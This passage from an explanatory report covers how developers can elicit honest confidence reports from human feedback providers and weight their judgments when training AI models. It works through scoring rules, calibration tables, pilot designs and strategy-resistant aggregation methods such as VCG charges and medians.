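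| Moderate | 45¢ | −30¢ | 63% to 67% sure |
| Complete | 60¢ | −60¢ | more than 67% sure |

The researchers wanted judges to abstain unless they were at least 60 percent sure, and the rule comes close to that. But the last column, which follows from the bonuses, shows that judges should claim complete confidence whether they are 70 or 99 percent sure. A developer that needs to tell these judges apart would have to space the payments differently.

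Judges' calibration also depends on what they read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people stated their confidence before and after reading AI-generated arguments. Their Brier score, where lower is better, improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after they read a debate. It worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after they read arguments from a single AI adviser who defended one side, and they were especially overconfident when they claimed high confidence. If the researchers scored only the probability of one answer, always saying "50 percent" would score 0.25, and only the people who had read a debate did better.

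*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that calibration varied less among 21 human judges after debates than after advice from one side. A provider who sees a chatbot's one-sided explanation before judging its answer may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Confidence reports from people can also help train an AI judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo gave overconfident probabilities when asked directly. After the researchers trained it on human judgments from the 2023 debate experiment, it became more accurate and better calibrated. The human judges had worked under a proper scoring rule, but there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how much the rule contributed.

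### A pilot with real providers

Since these experiments don't settle which method suits feedback work, a developer should test the options on its own providers. Suppose it randomly assigns 400 of them to four equal groups:

- **Unpaid confidence.** Providers choose a response and state their confidence from 50 to 100 percent. They earn a fixed 85 cents for each gold question.
- **Scored confidence.** They answer the same questions, but the quadratic rule sets their bonus, up to a dollar for each gold question.
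- **Skipping.** They earn a dollar for a right gold answer, 80 cents for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer.
- **Unpaid confidence with nothing to gain.** This group is the same as the first, except that the developer promises not to use the reports in deciding who gets work.

The first three groups should know that their reports or skips may affect the work they get, if that will be true in the full program. Without this, the pilot would have the same weakness as the laboratory studies. The fixed fee should match the average bonus in the other groups, since people might take more care simply because they earn more.

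Each provider judges 200 pairs, of which 40 are hidden gold questions with answers that specialists have verified. The gold questions should range from easy to hard, since providers who are right about nearly everything reveal little about their calibration. Everyone first takes a short quiz on the instructions. For the second group, the instructions could read:

> After each choice, say how likely it is that you are right, from 50 to 100 percent. Some questions have known answers, and we use them to work out your bonus. You can expect the largest bonus if you give the percentage you really believe. The full formula is on the help page.

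The third sentence mentions only the bonus because the developer can't promise that honesty will also get providers the most future work. The help page lets anyone check the rule without putting distracting numbers beside every answer. Few people may look, since one of 60 participants in Danz and colleagues' group without details asked to see the payment rule afterward. The developer should also pay the bonus weekly instead of showing a result after every question. Showing each result would identify the gold questions and encourage people to change their reports after a lucky or unlucky answer.

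### Building and reading the calibration table

To build a calibration table, the developer sorts the gold answers by stated confidence and calculates the share that were right at each level. In the invented data below, each group gave 4,000 gold answers and got 78 percent right.

| Stated confidence | Unpaid: answers | Unpaid: right | Scored: answers | Scored: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 200 | 54% | 600 | 55% |
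| 60–69% | 300 | 60% | 600 | 65% |
| 70–79% | 500 | 66% | 700 | 72% |
| 80–89% | 900 | 75% | 900 | 84% |
| 90–100% | 2,100 | 87% | 1,200 | 95% |

The scored group is close to perfectly calibrated. The unpaid group claims at least 90 percent confidence for more than half its answers but gets only 87 percent of those right. Its reports are still informative, because its accuracy rises with its confidence. The developer could read "90 percent or more" from this group as 87 percent.

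The fourth group, which has nothing to gain, helps show why the unpaid group is overconfident. Suppose the unpaid group's reports average 86 percent, 8 points above its accuracy. If the fourth group is equally accurate but its reports average 80 percent, about 6 of those 8 points are probably strategic, and the other 2 are more likely honest error.

Other problems produce different patterns, as in these invented examples:

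| Likely problem | Average confidence | Right overall | Right when confidence is below 75% | Right when confidence is 75% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration or sincere overconfidence | 93% | 75% | 60% | 76% |
| Caution | 64% | 82% | 79% | 93% |
| Confusion | 76% | 74% | 80% | 68% |
| Guessing | 55% | 51% | 51% | 50% |

Cautious providers know more than they claim. They may dislike risk, or they may be hedging as the Pittsburgh students did. If caution appears only in the scored group, the payment rule is probably causing it, and the developer should simplify the instructions or lower the stakes. In the skipping group, the developer can check for caution by paying providers a fixed fee to answer some of the items they skipped. If providers get 90 percent of those right, they are skipping too much.

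When accuracy falls as stated confidence rises, some providers may have misunderstood the scale, and the developer should check whether they also failed the quiz. A shared misconception can produce the same pattern, because providers will be confidently wrong wherever it applies. The developer should therefore also look at which questions they missed.

Someone who always says "50 percent" and is right half the time is honestly reporting that she is guessing. She may be guessing because she isn't reading the questions, which very fast answers would suggest, or because they are too hard for her, which normal speed would suggest. If she is right 80 percent of the time instead, she is either cautious or not bothering to think about her confidence.

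These patterns are much clearer for groups than for individuals. If 40 gold questions are spread over five confidence levels, each provider gives about eight answers at each level. For someone who is right 80 percent of the time, the measured accuracy at one level then has a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

### Choosing a method

The best-calibrated method isn't necessarily the most useful one. Skips also don't produce probabilities, so the developer needs a measure that applies to every group. Suppose, as in the earlier example about skipping, that accepting a wrong answer does $5 of harm and a second review costs $1. Then only answers less than 80 percent likely to be right are worth reviewing.

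The developer accepts answers above a cutoff and reviews the rest, including all skips. Suppose people earn $60 an hour. If stating confidence takes an extra 6 seconds in the unpaid group and 9 seconds in the scored group, the extra time costs 10 cents and 15 cents. If deciding whether to skip takes 3 seconds, it costs 5 cents. Bonuses average about 85 cents per gold question in every group, so they don't affect the comparison.

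| Method | Accepted | Accepted but wrong | Reviewed | Harm and review, per answer | Total with extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, accept at 80% or more | 3,000 | 498 | 1,000 | 87¢ | 97¢ |
| Unpaid, accept at 90% or more | 2,100 | 273 | 1,900 | 82¢ | 92¢ |
| Scored, accept at 80% or more | 2,100 | 204 | 1,900 | 73¢ | 88¢ |
| Skipping | 1,900 | 171 | 2,100 | 74¢ | 79¢ |

Reviewing every answer would cost a dollar per answer, so taking the unpaid group's reports at face value saves only 3 cents per answer. Raising the cutoff to 90 percent corrects for the group's overconfidence and saves another 5 cents. The developer should choose the cutoff using half of the providers and calculate the costs using the other half, because costs will look lower on the data used to choose the cutoff.

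The developer should also decide how to pick a winner before it sees the results. A sensible rule is to choose the cheapest method if it beats the next cheapest by more than twice the standard error of the difference, and otherwise to choose the simpler of the two. The calculation should treat each provider, rather than each answer, as one observation. If average costs vary between providers with a standard deviation of 30 cents, a comparison of two groups of 100 has a standard error of about 4 cents. Skipping's 9-cent lead over scored confidence is just over twice that, so skipping would win.

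A developer that needs probabilities to weight the training data can't use skips alone. Of the two remaining methods, scored confidence leads by only 4 cents, so under the rule the developer would choose unpaid confidence with the higher cutoff. That choice could become a mistake if providers gradually learn to say "95 percent" about everything, so the developer should keep a small group on scored confidence and repeat the comparison after a few months.

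## Using reported skill to weight and assign feedback

A developer with honest reports can give more weight to feedback from people who are more likely to be right. But the reports then affect how much each person's feedback counts as well as their bonus, which gives people new reasons to distort what they report.

### How much weight each person should get

Suppose several people independently judge which of two responses is correct, and both responses were equally likely to be correct beforehand. When someone with accuracy *a* picks response A, the odds that A is correct rise by a factor of *a*/(1 − *a*). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best weight for each vote is

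ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)).

Someone who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, someone who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41, and someone who guesses gets zero. One person at 90 percent outweighs three people at 60 percent, whose weights total 1.22.

The table shows how often a group of four gets the right answer when three are right 60 percent of the time and the fourth says she is right 90 percent of the time.

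| Counting method | Her claim is true | She is really right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One vote each, with a coin toss for ties | 75.6% | 64.8% |
| Weights based on her claim | 90.0% | 60.0% |

With these weights she always decides the result, so if her claim is false, the group is right only 60 percent of the time, compared with 64.8 percent for a plain majority of three people who are each right 60 percent of the time. Weighting by a true claim adds 14.4 percentage points and weighting by a false one subtracts 4.8, so using such claims raises accuracy on average only if more than a quarter of them are true. In the earlier example of an open screening question for tax lawyers, only 21 percent of the claims were true.

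The same formula works for confidence in a single answer. If two people choose A with 60 and 65 percent confidence and a third chooses B with 90 percent, B has the higher total weight, 2.20 to 1.02. Converting the difference back into a probability gives B a 76 percent chance of being correct.

### Using confidence as a training label

Let σ(*d*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>) be a reward model's usual prediction that a person will choose A when A's score is *d* higher than B's. If the record says only that someone chose A, training minimizes −ln σ(*d*). A *soft label* replaces this plain record with a probability *c* that A is better, and the loss becomes

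−[*c* ln σ(*d*) + (1 − *c*) ln(1 − σ(*d*))].

This loss is smallest when σ(*d*) equals *c*, so a label of 70 percent pulls the gap between the scores toward 0.85, and a label of 95 percent pulls it toward 2.94. With a plain record, by contrast, widening the gap always lowers the loss. If the model starts with equal scores, a label of 55 percent has a tenth of the effect of a label of 100 percent.

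Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) do something similar with direct preference optimization in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. They pool several people's probabilities and pick the winning response at random according to the pooled probability. Over many draws, the average loss is the same as with a soft label.

Soft labels can mislead the model when a provider doesn't know the answer. A label of 50 percent teaches the model that the two responses are equally good, although one may contain a dangerous dose. The developer can avoid this by combining several people's reports before training, since a report of 50 percent then adds nothing. If an item has only one report, the developer can reduce its weight in training or leave the item out.

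### How using reports changes them

Under the quadratic rule with a dollar at stake, a provider who is 70 percent sure loses an average of 1 cent by saying "80 percent". Suppose the developer also uses reported confidence to assign specialist tasks, which pay $1 more each. If the higher report raises her chance of getting the next specialist task by 5 percentage points, she gains an average of 5 cents, which the scoring rule doesn't account for.

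The problem can then get worse. Honest providers lose specialist tasks to people who exaggerate, so some of them start exaggerating or leave. The developer sees more reports above 80 percent than it has tasks to fill and raises the cutoff to 90. Anyone who wants the work now has to exaggerate more. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues more generally that annotators become strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers.

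Even a rule that gives more weight to accurate people can encourage exaggeration. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which a worker's next weight is 1 if her report was within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it was within 0.5, and zero otherwise. A worker who is 60 percent sure can expect a weight of 0.3 if she reports that honestly and 0.6 if she reports 80 percent or more.

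### Providers who want to steer the model

Some providers may care less about money than about making the model reflect their views. Logarithmic weights give them the most to gain from raising reports that are already near certainty. Raising a report from 95 to 99 percent adds 1.65 to its weight, more than raising it from 50 to 80 percent does.

The choice of scoring rule matters here. Suppose each unit of weight is worth 1 cent to a provider, every item is a gold question, and the highest report allowed is 99 percent. The table compares the versions of the quadratic and logarithmic rules that pay nothing for a report of 50 percent and $1 for being certain and right.

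| True confidence | Best report, quadratic rule | Best report, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| 90% | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| 95% | 99.0% | 95.7% |

Under the logarithmic rule, the penalty for exaggerating and the influence gained by it steepen in the same proportion near certainty, so the exaggeration stays small. The drawback is that the rule penalizes confident errors much more heavily.

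People can also gain influence by misstating what they like. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that estimate how strongly each person values different features of a response. In one example, with the features labeled here as detail and friendliness, the first provider cares only about detail and the second only about friendliness. Response A scores ½ on both. Response B scores ¾ on detail and zero on friendliness. If both people are honest, A has the higher total value. If the first provider pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail, the two opinions on friendliness cancel out and the system picks B. Her benefit rises from ½ to ¾, while the other provider's falls from ½ to zero.

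How much one person can distort the combined result depends on how the developer combines reports. Park and colleagues give an extreme case, a rule that takes the lowest probability anyone gives each response and rescales these to add up to 100 percent. If everyone else gives A a 20 percent chance and one person honestly says 60, the pooled figure is 33 percent. If she says about 87 percent instead, it rises to the 60 percent she believes, however many people disagree. With a plain average of ten people, the same lie would raise the figure only from 24 to about 27 percent.

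### Adjusting weights as results come in

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, propose making each provider's future influence depend on her past accuracy. Everyone starts with the same weight, and each round has three steps:

1. Providers state the probability that response A is better than response B.
2. The developer trains the model on the weighted average of their reports.
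3. The developer learns from customers which response was really better, and multiplies each provider's weight by 1 − *α* × (her average squared error), where *α* sets the speed of adjustment.

The multiplier is a version of the quadratic rule, so a provider expects the most weight if she reports honestly. This requires the weight to fall linearly with the squared error. Hedge, a common alternative, makes the weight fall exponentially, and Hao and Duan's 2026 paper proves that this rewards some exaggeration. The same paper shows that when a method estimates accuracy without an answer key, people can also gain weight by siding with the majority.

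Hao and Duan prove that over *T* rounds with *N* providers, the total squared error of the weighted average exceeds that of the best single provider by at most 3√(*T* ln *N* ÷ 2). This guarantee is weak over realistic periods. With 100 providers and 50 weekly rounds, it allows an average excess error of 0.64 per round, while always saying "50 percent" gives an error of 0.25. Getting the guaranteed excess below 0.05 per round would take about 8,300 weeks. In practice the method may work much faster. In Hao and Duan's 2026 simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had more than 90 percent of the weight by round 500. But because the workers were simulated, the result doesn't show how people would respond to the rule.

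The method also requires the right answer to become known eventually. The 2026 paper gives examples such as traffic reports, which a company can later check against road sensors, and notes that ordinary crowdsourcing tasks don't have such checks. If the checks are wrong with some small probability, a provider's best report differs from her belief by at most that probability. For feedback on tax or medicine, the developer could update the weights using only gold questions.

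A larger weakness is that Hao and Duan assume providers want as much total weight as possible. Someone who cares about a particular topic could build up weight with honest reports, then overstate her confidence on that topic. With 100 providers, 50 rounds and 20 questions a round, the recommended *α* is 0.29, and a provider who is 60 percent sure of one answer but reports 100 percent loses only about 0.2 percent of her weight on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore assume that people care about how the final model behaves.

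### Charging people for their effect on others

The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism* is economists' standard way to discourage people from distorting a shared decision. It charges each person for the loss she causes everyone else. Park and colleagues adapt it to probability reports. The developer chooses the pooled probability closest to all the reports overall, then charges each provider for how much further her report moved it from the others' reports.

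Suppose the developer measures distance by squared difference, so the pooled probability is the plain average. Suppose also that each unit of distance is worth $1 to everyone. Two providers give A a 20 percent chance, and a third believes the chance is 80 percent.

| Her report | Pooled probability | Her loss from disagreeing with the result | Charge | Total cost to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 16.0¢ | 8.0¢ | 24.0¢ |
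| 100% | 46.7% | 11.1¢ | 14.2¢ | 25.3¢ |

The charge outweighs what the third provider would gain by exaggerating, so she does best by being honest. Park and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the others report. The proof assumes that the developer knows how much each person would pay to change the result. If the third provider cared ten times as much about the result as the developer assumed, she would exaggerate and pay the higher charge.

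The charge also falls on people who disagree, whether or not they are right. If the third provider is a tax lawyer and the other two are repeating a myth, she pays 8 cents for her honest report and would pay nothing for agreeing with them. Park and colleagues suggest that AI companies or governments could impose such charges, but they don't test the charges in their experiments.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to people who can choose between options but can't put a price on them. The method estimates each person's costs from *K* choices and uses the estimates to set VCG payments. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, so halving it takes about four times as many choices.

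Landolt and colleagues tested this on a simulated electricity market in which households are paid to use less power. With 1,000 choices per household, a household that misstated its costs could gain up to 0.22 under a system that paid households what they asked for, but no more than 0.03 under VCG. They used invented households and assumed that the households' costs followed a simple formula. VCG payments also may not balance, so the organizer may have to cover a shortfall.

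### Combining reports so that exaggeration doesn't help

A median is harder to manipulate than an average. If five providers rate the importance of friendliness as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both the median and the average are 3. If the last provider says 100 instead, the average rises to 22 but the median stays at 3.

Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea. It estimates how much each provider values each feature, with a margin of error, and takes the median for each feature. It then chooses the model behavior that does best under the least favorable medians within those margins. The most a provider can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons she makes. The result approaches the best possible one as the numbers of providers and comparisons grow. However, if the number of providers doubles, each may have to make four times as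 many comparisons to keep the estimation error from growing.

These guarantees assume that people's preferences follow a simple formula, that the comparisons cover all the ways the model could behave, and that the developer can adjust each feature independently. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that without such assumptions, any method under which no one gains by lying can do *k* times worse than the best possible result when there are *k* providers. In the worst case, such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options.

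A simpler approach is to count which response people choose and ignore how strongly they prefer it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that nobody can gain by lying under this approach, provided the developer fixes everyone's weight before the reports arrive. The developer could base those weights on earlier gold questions. The result assumes that preferences follow a formula based on known features. Under similar assumptions, ordinary RLHF has the same property if people always pick the response they prefer.

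Ignoring how strongly people feel can lead to choices that do more harm than good. If nine people each gain $1 from a model's behavior and one loses $20, a majority vote approves it at a net loss of $11. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such losses have no upper limit in theory, though they were modest in four sets of real human choices. In one set, 2,387 people compared chatbot responses. Some of them ended up worse off than if the model had chosen at random, both when the researchers ignored strength of preference and when they maximized total benefit. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum benefit prevented the worst harm but lowered the average benefit. The guarantee also relies on people's reports of how strongly they feel, so it could again reward exaggeration.

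### Practical safeguards

Most developers could more easily start with simpler protections. One is to *shrink* a claim toward the provider's test results. If the developer treats a claim as equivalent to *m* gold questions and has tested the provider on *n* real ones, it can estimate her accuracy as

(*m* × claimed accuracy + *n* × tested accuracy) ÷ (*m* + *n*).

With *m* at 10, someone who claims 90 percent but gets 12 of 20 questions right has an estimated accuracy of 70 percent. Her weight falls from 2.20 to 0.85, so three people at 60 percent can outvote her if they agree. Some real experts also lose influence through bad luck. An expert who is normally right 90 percent of the time but gets only 16 of 20 has a weight of 1.61. Lying still helps a little, because claiming 90 percent instead of 60 raises the estimate by 10 points after 20 gold questions and by about 3 after 100.

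The developer can also recalibrate each person's confidence scale. If a provider's "90 percent" answers are right 75 percent of the time, her logarithmic weight at that level should be 1.10 instead of 2.20. Halving her weights at other levels too would turn "95 percent" into 81 percent and "99 percent" into 91 percent. This corrects consistent exaggeration, but not a few exaggerated reports on a favorite topic. It also penalizes people who have recently become better calibrated, until new results come in. The developer should correct only the figures it uses for weights and training labels, and still base payment on the original reports. Otherwise providers would have to guess the correction to know what to report.

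A cap on weights limits the damage when other checks fail. If no weight in the group of four can exceed 1, the person who claims 90 percent decides the result unless all three others disagree with her. The group is then right 86.4 percent of the time if her claim is true and 64.8 percent if her real accuracy is 60 percent. Compared with giving her full weight, the cap lowers the group's accuracy by 3.6 points in the first case and raises it by 4.8 points in the second.

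If the developer keeps confidence reports out of hiring and pay grades, as with the forecasts discussed earlier, it removes the strongest financial reason to exaggerate. It could still use confidence for training labels and to choose answers for review, but it would lose information about new providers and new topics, for which it has few test results. This also would not deter someone who wants to influence the model.

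### Protecting informed minorities

Nearly all these protections make it harder for one knowledgeable person to overrule a mistaken majority. Logarithmic weights have the same problem when people share a source of error. A tax lawyer who is right 95 percent of the time has a weight of 2.94, while five generalists who are each right 65 percent of the time have a combined weight of 3.10. If all five are repeating the same website, they provide only as much evidence as one generalist, whose weight is 0.62. But the formula counts them as five independent sources, so they outvote the lawyer. If weights were capped at 1, two generalists could outvote her.

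Deciding whose judgments count can also change what the model learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from their dataset about harmful content, many majority verdicts reversed and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points. Some of the people a filter removes may have had good reasons for disagreeing, though this result doesn't show which verdicts were right.

A developer can protect informed dissent by sending some disagreements to review instead of settling them by weighting the answers. The developer should choose which ones to review based on the dissenting provider's tested record on the topic, not stated confidence, because anyone could force a review by claiming to be confident. If the lawyer disagrees with the majority on 3 percent of 10,000 comparisons, reviewing those disagreements at $5 each would cost $1,500. A second specialist should see the reasons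 on both sides, but not how many people took each side.
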